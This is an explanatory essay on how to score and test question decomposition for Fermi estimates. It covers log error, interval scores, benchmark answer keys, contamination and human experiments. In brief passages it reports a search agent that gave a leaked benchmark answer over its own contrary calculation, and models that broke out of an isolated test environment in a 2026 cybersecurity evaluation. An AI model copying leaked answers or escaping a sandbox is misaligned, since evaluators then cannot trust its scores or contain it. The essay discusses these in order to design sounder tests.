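Under absolute log error, the worker should give the median, 100,000. Under squared log error, the best answer is the mean of the logs, here 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.4, which converts to about 250,000. The worker knows this number is wrong, but it reduces the error if the true answer is a billion. If only answers within half an order of magnitude count, the worker should give the middle of the one-order-wide band that holds the most probability. Here that is 1,000, which has a 40% chance of passing.

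The fp-score behaves more like the pass mark than one might expect. Answering 1,000 has an expected score of 0.50 and answering 100,000 has one of 0.43, because the billion is more than three orders of magnitude from both and adds nothing to either score. The worker does best by giving a number they think is probably too low. With the cap at 5 orders, 100,000 is the better answer again.

If a belief is symmetric on the log scale and has a single peak, all these answers coincide. Otherwise, Gneiting advises telling people the scoring function in advance or naming the point wanted, such as the median. For trees of multiplied leaves, the mean of the logs has an advantage. If each leaf worker reports it, converted back from the log scale, the product of their reports is the corresponding figure for the root, which isn't generally true of medians.

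### Grading an interval

A supervisor would treat "a hundred thousand, give or take a factor of two" very differently from "a hundred thousand, but it could be anything". To score the uncertainty as well, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked language models for a lower exponent L and an upper exponent U, and applied the Winkler interval score:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true exponent falls outside the interval)

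Lower scores are better. If the true exponent is inside the interval, the distance is zero and only the width counts. The worker allows a chance α that the true exponent falls outside the interval, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1 and a multiplier of 20.

Suppose a model gives the 90% interval [4, 6], meaning 10,000 to a million, and the true exponent is 8. The interval is 2 orders of magnitude wide and misses by 2, so the score is 2 + 20 × 2 = 42. The interval [4, 8] would have scored 4. Even [0, 20], which is too wide to be useful, would have scored 20, a smaller penalty than the narrow interval received for missing.

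The multiplier is meant to reward honest intervals. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty for a miss by 20 times as much if the truth lies higher still. The change therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of that is above 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so a worker gets the best expected score by leaving a 5% chance on each side, which makes an honest 90% interval. Epstein and colleagues prove this for any belief about a positive quantity. The models' intervals were far too narrow.

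This score has no upper limit, and the multiplier rises to 200 for a 99% interval, so a few bad misses can dominate an average. Greenberg is willing to accept a weaker incentive for honesty in exchange for bounded scores that users find intuitive, and he designed an "Order of magnitude" rule for intervals with those aims.

### How many questions grading saves

Grading the size of a miss should let an experimenter detect an improvement with fewer questions. Suppose the log errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a new method reduces their spread from 1.0 to 0.75, so that a typical miss shrinks from a factor of 10 to a factor of 5.6. The experimenter gives each method its own set of questions and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of questions needed for each method is

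n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of the two variances) ÷ (difference between the two averages)²

The formula uses the averages and variances of whatever score the experimenter chooses. The average absolute log error is 0.80 times the spread, so it falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The two variances add up to 0.57, and the formula gives about 112 questions per method. If estimates are instead scored as passing when they are within half an order of magnitude of the true answer, the share of passes rises from 38% to 50%, and the formula gives about 304 questions per method.

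| Score | Old method | New method | Questions per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute log error | 0.80 | 0.60 | 112 |
| Squared log error | 1.00 | 0.56 | 108 |
| Within half an order | 38% | 50% | 304 |
| Within one order | 68% | 82% | 158 |

Using 192 fewer questions matters when each one needs a tree. With five workers per tree, as in the school example, a method needs 560 answers instead of 1,520. But part of this reduction comes from avoiding a badly placed pass mark, since a more lenient pass mark, at a factor of ten, needs only 158 questions.

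Giving both methods the same questions and comparing their errors question by question will usually reduce the number of questions needed further, because some questions are hard whichever method is used. Repeating a few questions many times is not a substitute for asking more questions, since a model tends to repeat its error. For this reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič treated the question as the unit of analysis even though they collected about 350 answers per question from most models.

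### Where log scoring goes wrong

The calculation above assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but real errors can be much more extreme. Across the answers that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected from small language models on realFP, the median absolute log error was 1.86, the mean was 3.65 and the largest was 142. For a bell curve centred on zero, the mean would be only about 1.2 times the median. One miss of 142 orders of magnitude among 112 questions adds almost 1.3 to the average, which is more than six times the difference the experiment was designed to detect. Squared log error looks slightly better than absolute error in the table, but it would be unusable on data like these because it gives outliers even more weight.

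A cap at 5 limits the damage from that one answer to 0.045, but it also gives no credit to a method that reduces ten-order misses to six-order misses. Researchers also need to set the cap before they see the results, since they could otherwise choose one that favours their method.

Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Fortuna and Bertalanič could use only the 529 of 557 test questions in their copy of realFP that had a positive, finite reference answer. Zeros and negative numbers are a bigger problem in workers' answers than in the answer key, because a tree that includes a subtraction can easily produce them. Discarding such answers makes the method that produced them look more accurate than it is, so it seems fairer to give them the worst score on the scale. Adding 1 to every number before taking logs gives zero a logarithm, but it makes the score depend on the unit, such as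 litres or cubic metres.

Log scoring penalizes errors too lightly when everybody roughly knows the quantity. Armstrong and colleagues asked how many families lived in the United States in 1970, and the median error ratios were between 1.2 and 1.4 in every group that got the question. Those two ratios give fp-scores of 0.97 and 0.95, a difference that would be easy to overlook. But the true figure was 57 million, so an estimate 1.4 times too high is off by 23 million families. An estimate of 74 °C for human body temperature would score 0.90. Log scoring makes sense when people could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten or more. For anything else, percentage points or plain differences are more informative.

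Some answer keys record only a power of ten, including the key to a set of Science Olympiad questions that both Epstein and colleagues and Fortuna and Bertalanič use. Under the competition's rules, a number rounds up to the next power of ten if its coefficient in scientific notation is 5 or more, so a key of 8 covers everything from 50 million to just under 500 million. On a log scale, this range extends further above 100 million than below it. Rounding up from about 3.2 would centre it. If a researcher scores unrounded estimates against 10⁸, a perfectly accurate estimate can therefore have a log error anywhere from −0.30 to +0.70.

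If the true values are spread evenly over that range on the log scale, the perfect worker appears to overestimate by 0.2 orders on average, has an average absolute error of 0.29, and fails the half-order test on a fifth of the questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič describe the offset as running from 0 to 1, which would be right if the key dropped the leading part of each number. They avoid comparing models' bias on this set with their bias on realFP. Asking workers for a whole exponent, as the competition does, removes the offset but brings back a sharp boundary. A team that answers 510 million when the truth is 490 million loses two of its five points for an error of 4%.

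On all of these scores, a lucky estimate also does as well as a well-reasoned one. The root can be accurate because a leaf that is ten times too high cancels one that is ten times too low, or even when the whole tree is nonsense, as with T5's "stations in Europe". Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of luck when comparing methods, but it doesn't help a supervisor who has one answer to approve. Kalyan and colleagues therefore score T5's programs separately, checking whether a program runs, how close its result is, and whether it uses the right facts from a list they supplied. The last check comes closest to grading the reasoning, but it is unavailable in the hardest version of their task, where the model gets only the question and has to find its own facts.

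## Public question sets, their reference answers, and answers that can be looked up

Log error depends as much on the reference answer as on the estimate, and researchers usually take the reference answer from a public question set. Four sets appear repeatedly in work on language models.

| Set | Questions | Source of the reference answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| realFP | 928 | web pages, quizzes and Olympiads | Jelly beans in a bucket |
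| synthFP | 10,000 | formulas applied to a database of objects | Olympic pools in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool |
| Open Science Olympiad collection | about 2,500 | tournament answer keys | Pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania |
| MARBLES | 15 | counting by hand | Marbles in a measuring cup |

Kalyan and colleagues split realFP into 185 questions for training a model, 185 for adjusting it and 558 for the final test. They took the questions and answers from sources including a Reddit forum for estimation puzzles, and annotators then wrote the supporting facts and the programs. A typical program has two sub-questions, but 176 questions (19%) have a longer chain of up to ten. The school question, with four sub-questions, is one of the more elaborate ones. Among the test questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič could score, the answers range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, with the middle half between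 about 60 and 40 million.

The realFP team generated synthFP as an easier set of questions for models to practise on. They wrote 12 templates, such as "How many x fit in y?", attached a formula to each, and filled the gaps with about 500 objects from The Measure of Things, an online resource. One resulting question is how much tennis balls would weigh if they were as dense as bones. About half the questions have an extra level because the solution describes one object by comparison with another. To compare Indianapolis with Dublin airport, for instance, the solver first has to convert the area of Indianapolis from multiples of the island of Nauru.

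In *Fermi Questions Practice Website* (2023), a graduating high-school student who goes by landy8697 describes building a tool for practising Science Olympiad questions for a competition. The student then released it with about 1,200 questions from public tests, and it had 2,500 within two months. Epstein and colleagues drew 500 training and 500 test questions from it for their benchmark, FermiEval. Each answer is a power of ten with no coefficient.

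MARBLES, the guesstimation set in *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025), has 15 questions asking how many marbles, M&Ms or US quarters fit in each of five containers, including a shot glass and an Altoids tin. The researchers measured each quantity themselves, three times, and used the median as the reference answer. The answers range from 13 to 382.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) is a newer set that moves away from the classic Fermi question. It contains 178 statistics, collected by having a computer filter public data on salaries, company finance and health by randomly chosen conditions. One is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. An estimator can start from the average adult and adjust, but there is no obvious product of factors to divide among five workers. The set therefore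 tests estimation more than decomposition, and Fortuna and Bertalanič still ran their 2026 experiments on realFP, the Science Olympiad questions and MARBLES.

### How well anybody knows the answers

Anyone with a measuring cup and a bag of marbles can check the reference answer to MARBLES. Almanac figures, such as a country's population or its car sales, are nearly as reliable if the question names the year. Many other reference answers are estimates, like the one for the school.

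The realFP reference answer for the number of people in the air over Europe, 85,090, is itself an estimate. The program behind it multiplies 1,270,000 people airborne worldwide by 0.067, given in the supporting fact as Europe's fraction of the Earth. Europe makes up about 7% of the Earth's land but only 2% of its whole surface, so the calculation assumes that the world's air passengers are spread evenly over land, with none over the sea. If a group of workers used flight schedules and arrived at 300,000, their answer might well be better than the reference answer, but it would have an error ratio of 3.5 and fail the half-order test.

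Tournament keys contain plain mistakes too. Epstein and colleagues print four sample questions with their answers, and the first answer, the exponent for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, is wrongly given as 13. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so a square grid of pennies takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁴, and the exponent should be 14. A contestant who answered 14 would receive three points out of five. A researcher who scored an answer of 3.3 × 10¹⁴ against 10¹³ would record a log error of 1.5. The practice site has had a form for reporting such mistakes since July 2023, but corrections made there don't reach copies that researchers have already downloaded.

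Fortuna and Bertalanič used the models' own answers to look for bad labels in realFP. They flagged a question when the models' estimates were close together (the middle half spanned at most one order of magnitude) but missed the reference answer by at least 1.5 orders. They flagged 29 of 529 questions, or 5.5%. Four of the 29 had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the rest were ill-posed, so there may be no correct answer to replace the old one.

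The true share of bad labels could be higher or lower than 5.5%. Models that learned from similar text can agree on a wrong number, so some of the flagged answers may be fine. But the rule misses errors smaller than a factor of about 30 and any mistake the models share with the annotator. If the true figure for Europe is 300,000, the audit would not have caught the error.

Removing the 29 questions lowered the median absolute log error from 1.86 to 1.78. Some drop was inevitable, since the rule selects questions on which the models score badly. The small drop suggests that bad labels are not the main reason models do poorly on realFP. Bad labels will matter more as workers improve. If the models are right about all 29, a worker who knew every true value would average only about 0.95 to 0.97 on the fp-score.

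Kalyan and colleagues also acknowledge a "high US-centric bias" in the culture and vocabulary of realFP. MARBLES, which refers to quarters and Altoids tins, has the same slant. Chuang and colleagues found some evidence that this matters in a related task. Models did worse at predicting the 2025 German federal election than at predicting Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state in 2024. An experimenter who hires workers outside the United States would partly be measuring how much they know about America, which probably affects their leaf estimates more than how they decompose the questions.

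### Finding the root, finding the leaves and remembering the question

Even a good reference answer can be useless if workers can find it. A *root lookup* happens when a worker searches for the main question and copies the answer. The question about the school's water and the rest of realFP are online, with their answers, facts and programs. The practice site described in *SciOly Fermi Practice* lets visitors retrieve Science Olympiad questions by tournament, season and number. A good score after a root lookup is no evidence about decomposition, because the worker would have given the same answer without a tree.

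A *leaf lookup* is a search for one of the inputs, such as the number of students in a typical school. It reduces leaf errors but doesn't fix a bad tree, so a good score still suggests that the group split the question sensibly. To decide whether a leaf lookup is cheating, a tester can use the criterion in *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026): prior access to information contaminates a score only if it lets the system reach that score without the capability the tester claims to measure.

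Participants shouldn't look up answers to sub-questions (leaf lookups) if the experiment is meant to show that people can estimate well from rough knowledge. Leaf lookups seem legitimate if it is meant to show that a group can answer a hard question by passing around small pieces of it. A real supervisor who doubted the figure of 516 students would look it up, so forbidding this makes the experiment less like supervision. Looking up the answer to the whole question (a root lookup) should be ruled out in both cases, because the result would then support neither claim.

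The distinction between looking up a leaf and looking up the root holds only if the root answer doesn't follow trivially from the leaf. A worker who splits annual car sales into twelve times monthly sales, and then looks up the monthly figure, has in effect looked up the root answer. The methods being compared also need the same search access. If only the decomposing workers may search, the comparison partly measures the effect of search. If everyone may search, direct estimators have an advantage on published questions, because they see the root question and most of the isolated workers do not.

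A language model may also have *memorised* a published question during training. This is harder to detect than a root lookup because there is no search history. Reading the model's reasoning may not help, since the model could have memorised the published program too. A suspiciously precise answer is a better clue. A model estimating from scratch might put the school's weekly use at 50,000 or 70,000 litres, but one that answers 65,016 has probably memorised the question.

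Memorising a question's answer is different from knowing the facts at the leaves of its decomposition. A well-read person might know the population of Chicago, as a model might, and nobody can make a Fermi estimate without such facts. Memorisation can't explain most of the answers small models give on realFP, since the best of the 15 that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested came within half an order of magnitude on only about a third of the questions. Larger models may have memorised more.

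Dividing the work gives some protection against memorisation. The worker who gets the question about one student's daily water use has no reason to recall a school's weekly total. If a computer does the multiplication, the worker at the root can't replace the product with a remembered number. But that worker writes the sub-questions and could put a remembered figure in them, for example by asking about "a school of 516".

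### How often models find or remember the answers

Leakage has been measured on other kinds of benchmark. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. For about 3% of the questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the exam with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. One agent noticed that its calculation disagreed with the answer it had found, but gave the found answer anyway.

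Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions to check whether those questions were simply easier. Accuracy fell by about 15% across the three benchmarks they tested. However, the leak depends on the search tool, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

Older question sets seem to leak more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested an agent on six sets of medical questions and found that it could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets. Exam-preparation sites, forums and data repositories had reposted questions of this kind. When the agent found an answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. But Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by at most 4%, presumably because the agent could have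 answered many of the leaked questions anyway.

Neither study included Fermi questions, but realFP and the Science Olympiad collection also consist largely of questions that were already public when somebody gathered them.

A log score is also more sensitive to copying than these figures suggest, because a copied reference answer has a log error of zero, which honest estimates almost never achieve. If a method's average absolute log error is 0.80 and its workers then find and copy the answers to a quarter of the questions, the average drops to 0.60, provided those questions are no easier than the rest. This is equivalent to the average miss shrinking from a factor of about 6.3 to about 4. If the workers copy only 3% of the answers, the average drops to 0.78.

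A model's existing knowledge can matter even more than what it finds by searching. BrowseComp questions are supposed to require long web searches, but the best model in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) got 44.5% of them right without tools, counting a question as right if any of four attempts succeeded. The model may not have memorised the questions, since broad knowledge also produces good guesses, but removing search still left it able to answer many of them.

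### What the remedies cost

Closed-book rules work well for people in a room, such as Science Olympiad teams, who get 50 minutes, scrap paper and something to write with. For a model, the experimenter has to remove the tools, because an instruction not to look for the answer works only if the model follows it. Angulo and colleagues exclude such instructions from their list of controls for this reason. Isolating the computer can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when models in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of theirs. For Fermi questions, the more common problem is that a model may have memorized the answer, which closed-book rules can't prevent.

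Bans on searching also make the task less realistic. Workers have to guess the answers to leaf questions that any supervisor would look up, so a bad score may reflect a poor decomposition or just poor general knowledge. Evans and colleagues accepted this drawback in 2018, when they barred participants from searching.

A less drastic option is to let workers search a fixed library of documents that contains the answers to the leaf questions but not to the root question. Chen et al. (2026) argue for fixed collections in search benchmarks because pages on the live web appear, change and vanish, and some of them leak answers. But the library has to be good, because a worker who searches for a leaf's answer and can't find it may do worse than one who never searches. In *LiveBrowseComp*, six models averaged 26.1% with no search and 6.2% when they searched a library from which the experimenters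 had removed the supporting documents.

Han and colleagues also tried limiting searches to pages older than the benchmark. This would be less useful for realFP, since many of its questions were on the web before the data set existed.

Asking about an invented combination of quantities makes it harder, more directly, to look up the answer to the root question. An example is "How many weeks of the school's water would it take to fill the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool?" Nobody is likely to have published the answer, and workers who look up the pool's volume still have to work out how to use it. The reference answer can also be quite accurate if the experimenter chooses inputs that somebody has measured. But the answer has no practical use, and the wording of the question reveals much of the decomposition tree.

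The random conditions in OpenEstimate serve the same purpose, but 19 of its 178 statistics have no conditions, and Renda and colleagues acknowledge that training data may already contain a few of the statistics. Anyone with the underlying data and a spreadsheet could calculate the rest, so the test still needs closed-book rules. The reference answers are also slightly uncertain because they come from finite samples.

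The quantities don't vary much, which is a bigger drawback for studying decomposition. A condition qualifies if it shifts the average by as little as 5%, so a worker who ignored it could have a log error of only 0.02. Renda and colleagues compare the model's error with that of an estimate from five random records, which suits such quantities better than counting orders of magnitude.

Templates can easily produce invented combinations. With 500 objects, "How many x fit in y?" has almost 250,000 possible versions, although some objects have no volume on record. But a model can learn the template. After Kalyan and colleagues trained T5 on synthFP, its direct answers to new synthFP questions scored 0.84 on the fp-score, but the programs it wrote for them scored only 0.18. On realFP, its direct answers scored 0.13. T5 had apparently learned to predict answers from the templates and objects without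 learning to break a question down.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) found a similar effect on other benchmarks in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. When they trained models on items with the same content as test questions but different wording, accuracy on *other* questions from the same benchmark rose by up to 22 percentage points, while related benchmarks mostly showed no gain. Rewording a published Fermi question, or putting new objects into an old one, may therefore protect less against contamination than it seems to. Templates also remove a realistic difficulty, because a supervisor's questions don't come in one of 12 known forms.

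Models can't answer questions about recent quantities from memory, at least for a while. The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* all depend on facts less than 90 days old and leave out widely reported events. No model got more than 2% of them right without tools. Human searchers needed about as much effort as they did on BrowseComp, so the new questions don't seem to be inherently harder. But each has a single published answer that can be looked up, which makes them poor tests of estimation.

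Chuang and colleagues instead wrote forecasting questions, which can contain a close estimate of the answer. One gives Ford's vehicle sales for the second quarter of 2023, 531,662, and asks for the figure a year later. A large carmaker's sales rarely double or halve in a year, so a worker could repeat the old number and get an excellent log score. Chuang and colleagues also warn that the answers may appear in the training data of more recent models.

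Measuring something new avoids this until the experimenter publishes the result. However, quantities people can measure on a kitchen table tend to fall within a small range. A worker who ignored the questions in MARBLES and answered 70 to every one would never miss by more than a factor of 5.5, and so would have an fp-score of at least 0.75. Larger unpublished quantities would separate good workers from bad ones more clearly, but somebody would have to go out and count them.

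Angulo and colleagues point out that keeping the questions private stops a model from learning them, but the model may still have learned the source material or the pattern of the questions, or may find the answer during the test. Learning the source material matters less with Fermi questions if it supplies only the leaves of the decomposition. A private test set also prevents other researchers from checking the work.

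Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, propose using each private set once, then publishing and retiring it. They generate a new set from recent research papers every six months and compare each model's scores on public and private questions. A much higher score on the public questions suggests contamination, though the private questions may be harder. With Fermi questions, an experimenter could check whether they are harder by giving both sets to people who have seen neither.

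The last remedy is to give the solver the facts. Kalyan and colleagues did this in two versions of their task. One supplied only the facts needed, and a harder one added distractors to make a list of 20. They took the distractors from similar questions because they had found that random ones made the task no harder. Supplying the facts removes the need for leaf lookups and most of the doubt about the reference answer. If the facts include 18 litres per student and 516 students, the reference answer is calculated from those figures, whether or not real schools use that much.

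An experimenter could also change the facts to expose memorisation. With 30 litres and 800 students the answer becomes 168,000, so a reply of 65,016 would show that the model had memorised the original answer. However, the list of facts reveals much of the tree. A worker who sees the litres per student next to the number of students can easily tell what to multiply. Supervisors don't normally get a list that is certain to contain everything relevant, and part of their job is to notice what is missing, such as the kitchen.

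## Whether people estimate better when a question is broken down

In 1975, Armstrong and colleagues gave 151 business students up to five questions whose answers were on record. They asked how many families lived in the United States in 1970 (57 million), how many students dropped out of high school in 1969 (2.69 million), how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in a year (51 million), how many pounds of tobacco the country produced (1.8 billion), and how many postcards Philadelphia schoolchildren sent in to win a rock concert (66.5 million). About half of the students answered directly. The others answered only the lowest-level sub-questions from a breakdown of each question.

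Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the trees without knowing the answers. The film tree starts with the US population, followed by questions about family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used, and the share of the film that was colour. The tobacco tree has 14 leaves because it covers cigarettes, pipes, cigars and chewing tobacco separately.

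The students worked in three groups, and not every group got every question, which left 13 comparisons. Splitting the question did significantly better in nine of them and trivially worse in one (a median error ratio of 6.0 against 5.9). It also prevented many very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed estimates.

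The most striking result is from the first group, where breaking down the tobacco question cut the median error ratio from 103.2 to 2.1. The ratio fell much less in the other two groups, from 18.0 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7. Each median comes from only about 25 people, and the median error of direct guesses differed more than tenfold between groups, so the first result was probably lucky.

The researchers also told the third group to use the full 15 minutes, while the other groups heard that the task would take less than 15. The third group's direct guesses about film and tobacco were the best of the three, and its gain on tobacco was the smallest. Part of the benefit of a tree may therefore be that it makes people think for longer, an objection that a commenter also raises under the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*. This evidence is only suggestive, because the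 researchers had also reworded the questions and reversed their order.

Splitting did little to help with the postcard question. The median estimate was still off by a factor of 148 in one group and 185 in the other. People had to estimate the population of Philadelphia, the share in high school, the share of those who took part, and the number of cards each participant wrote. If 300,000 students took part, each wrote more than 200 cards by hand, which few people would guess. Splitting the question isolated this surprising number but made it no easier to estimate. MacGregor and Armstrong later admitted that the 1975 article had printed the answer as 66.5 *billion* cards, and that other researchers had cited this figure without questioning it.

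### Large numbers that nobody knows

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting a question helps mainly when the quantity is both very large and unfamiliar. They first reanalyzed a 1988 experiment by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, which had 16 questions of the same type. Six of the quantities, including the amounts of gasoline, cigarettes and mail, had more than seven digits and drew widely scattered guesses. On these, the typical error ratio fell from 99.3 for direct guesses to 3.0 with a tree. On five smaller quantities that people agreed about more, such as the numbers of physicians and marriages, the ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.3.

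MacGregor and Armstrong pooled each group's estimates by their geometric mean before comparing them with the truth, so these ratios describe groups rather than individuals. Even the pooled direct guess was typically off by a factor of almost 100. Asking more people wouldn't have helped much, since they shared the error, but breaking the question into parts removed most of it.

However, MacGregor and Armstrong sorted the questions after the data were in, chose a cut-off that divided them roughly evenly, and left five questions out of both categories. They therefore ran a new experiment in which 280 people, recruited through advertisements in the University of Oregon's student newspaper, made 1,078 estimates on ten questions. This time, a "large" answer had at least seven digits. MacGregor and Armstrong randomly assigned each participant to guess directly or receive a tree.

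The table converts their average error ratios into absolute log errors.

| Question | True value | Direct | With a tree | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 1.53 | 0.23 | −1.30 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 0.89 | 1.04 | +0.15 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 1.30 | 1.20 | −0.10 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 1.97 | 0.27 | −1.70 |
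| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 1.24 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide a year | 4.2 billion | 1.66 | 0.84 | −0.82 |
| *Average of the six large quantities* | | 1.43 | 0.76 | −0.67 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar in inches | 3.71 | 0.26 | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| US presidents | 41 | 0.09 | 0.13 | +0.04 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 0.69 | 1.67 | +0.98 |
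| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 1.02 | 1.29 | +0.27 |
| *Average of the four small quantities* | | 0.51 | 0.81 | +0.30 |

(MacGregor and Armstrong date the bank failures to 1993, but 4,004 fits 1933, in the depths of the Depression, so the year is probably a misprint.)

On the large quantities, the trees reduced the average miss from a factor of 27 to a factor of about 6. On the small ones, they increased it from about 3 to between 6 and 7. People who used a tree were therefore about equally accurate on both kinds of question, but direct guesses were much worse for large quantities, which left more room for improvement.

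The benefit is less certain than the averages suggest. Three of the six questions, on area, accidents and wheat, account for nearly all of it. If each question counts as one observation, as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's work with language models, the average change is −0.67, with a 95% interval from about −1.43 to +0.10. Six questions are too few to exclude the possibility that breaking a question down has no effect, although the 1988 results also suggest a benefit.

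The evidence of harm is weaker still. In their reanalysis, MacGregor and Armstrong had counted a number as extreme only if it had more than seven digits, but they loosened the rule before the new experiment. Under the old rule, the area of the United States would count as a small quantity. The average error on the small questions would then be 0.72 for direct guesses and 0.69 with a tree, so the harm would disappear. On the remaining five large questions, using a tree would still reduce the average error, from 1.41 to 0.87.

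### Why the published gains look bigger

MacGregor and Armstrong measure improvement by subtracting one error ratio from the other, which makes gains look larger where the errors were larger to begin with. The error ratio fell from 19.95 to 15.85 on the athletic shoe question, a difference of 4.10, and from 1.82 to 1.41 on the half-dollar question, a difference of 0.41. Both ratios fell by a little over a fifth, and log error fell slightly more on the half-dollar question, but subtraction makes the improvement on the shoe question look ten times as large.

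Their headline result has the same problem. They describe the median of the six differences for large quantities, 19.78, as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy", but 19.78 comes from subtraction, so it isn't a factor. Log error fell by 0.67 on average, which is a 4.7-fold improvement. Likewise, they report a 458% increase in error for small quantities, but the error about doubled. This doesn't affect their significance tests, which they ran on logarithms.

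The 1975 paper's second conclusion, that splitting helps most where people know least, also depends on subtracting one error ratio from another. In the third group, the error ratio fell from 351.0 to 184.7 on the postcard question and from 5.1 to 2.7 on the film question. Subtraction gives gains of 166.3 and 2.4, but splitting nearly halved the ratio in both cases. Measured in log error, the gains across all three groups still tend to be larger on harder questions, though the pattern is less consistent than Armstrong and colleagues reported.

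### Car accidents and Argentine immigrants

In the 1994 experiment, breaking the question down helped most on car accidents, where the error ratio fell from 93.33 to 1.86, and hurt most on Argentine immigrants, where it rose from 4.89 to 46.77.

Americans had 24.1 million car accidents a year, but the middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million. At least three quarters of the participants were therefore too low by a factor of about 16 or more. MacGregor and Armstrong had expected this because people with no feel for a huge number tend to replace it with one that looks more reasonable. Language models compress magnitudes in a similar way. A decomposition tree can avoid the huge number by using a rate that people can judge from their own family and friends. For instance, 24.1 million accidents a year is roughly one for every ten Americans.

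With the tree, the middle half of the estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, a range that includes the true value. These estimates were more scattered than the direct guesses but much more accurate, so a supervisor who trusted the group with closer agreement would have chosen the worse estimates.

But at least one of the published figures must be wrong. If a quarter of the estimates were below 1.2 million and a quarter above 63 million, the average error ratio would have to be at least about 2.7, not 1.86. A ratio of 2.7 would still be a very large improvement.

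The immigration question had a small answer, 2,800, and people had a fair idea of it. The middle half of their direct guesses ran from 2,000 to 20,000. When they used the tree, the middle half of their estimates ran from 4,000 to 550,000. One leaf was the US population, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of almost two. That accounts for only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so most of the added error must have come from the other leaves.

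This could happen because the other factors have to multiply to about one in 90,000 to get from about 250 million Americans to 2,800 immigrants. Someone who thinks in percentages and guesses a tenth of one percent gets 250,000. Here the tree introduced a huge number that wasn't in the original question. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) supplied the population. That would remove the error in one leaf, but it would still be difficult to judge such a tiny share.

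The size of the answer is therefore a rough guide at best. For six of the questions, MacGregor and Armstrong also checked whether people's estimates of the leaves were less scattered than their direct guesses. The leaf estimates were less scattered for wheat and the half-dollar, where splitting helped, and for the presidents, where it barely mattered. Splitting made estimates worse for *TV Guide*, the immigrants and the bank failures, where the leaf estimates were no less scattered than the direct guesses. Anyone who decided whether to split a question by counting the digits in its answer would have chosen wrongly on both *TV Guide* and the half-dollar.

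People's ratings of their own knowledge are less useful for predicting whether a tree will help. On a scale from 1 to 10, the participants who guessed directly rated their knowledge at 2.24 for wheat and 2.15 for Argentine immigrants. Using a tree improved the wheat estimates by 0.82 orders of magnitude but worsened the immigrant estimates by 0.98. An experimenter can't tell these questions apart by asking people how much they know, but can by testing the leaves on a small group.

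Splitting the question also made people slightly less confident. Those who guessed directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. Those with a tree expected 32.6%, but only 9.0% were. Both groups were badly overconfident. The trees prevented many huge misses, which improves a log score, but they did not produce more near-exact answers, so they would not help a supervisor who needs a figure to within 10%.

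### Groups that find their own breakdown

More recent experiments let people choose how to split the question. In three studies in Argentina, reported in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), people answered eight questions alone and then discussed four of them in a chatroom for up to five minutes each.

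The 500 participants in the first study worked in groups of four, without instructions on how to agree. Trained raters scored how far each conversation relied on Fermi estimation. Conversations with higher scores tended to end in more accurate answers, but the correlation with error was −0.20, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in error. Longer conversations didn't produce significantly more accurate answers, which is weak evidence against the idea that breaking a question down helps by making people spend more time on it.

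The second study was an experiment with 240 people. Half of the groups watched a video telling them to break the question down, and the other half watched one telling them to share their initial guesses and combine them. The groups that broke the question down did better by 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.61, which includes zero. If both sets of errors follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 0.26 means that a group that broke the question down would beat a group that pooled its guesses about 57% of the time. The difference is significant in a rank-based test (p = 0.039), but that test treats 129 conversations among at most 60 groups as independent.

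In the third study, all 160 participants were told to split the question, and half worked alone while the other half worked in groups. Those in groups had final errors that were smaller by 0.26 standard deviations, and they improved more on their initial guesses, by 0.58 standard deviations. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that splitting works better collectively. But the study had no groups that discussed the questions without splitting them, so the advantage may come simply from talking to other people.

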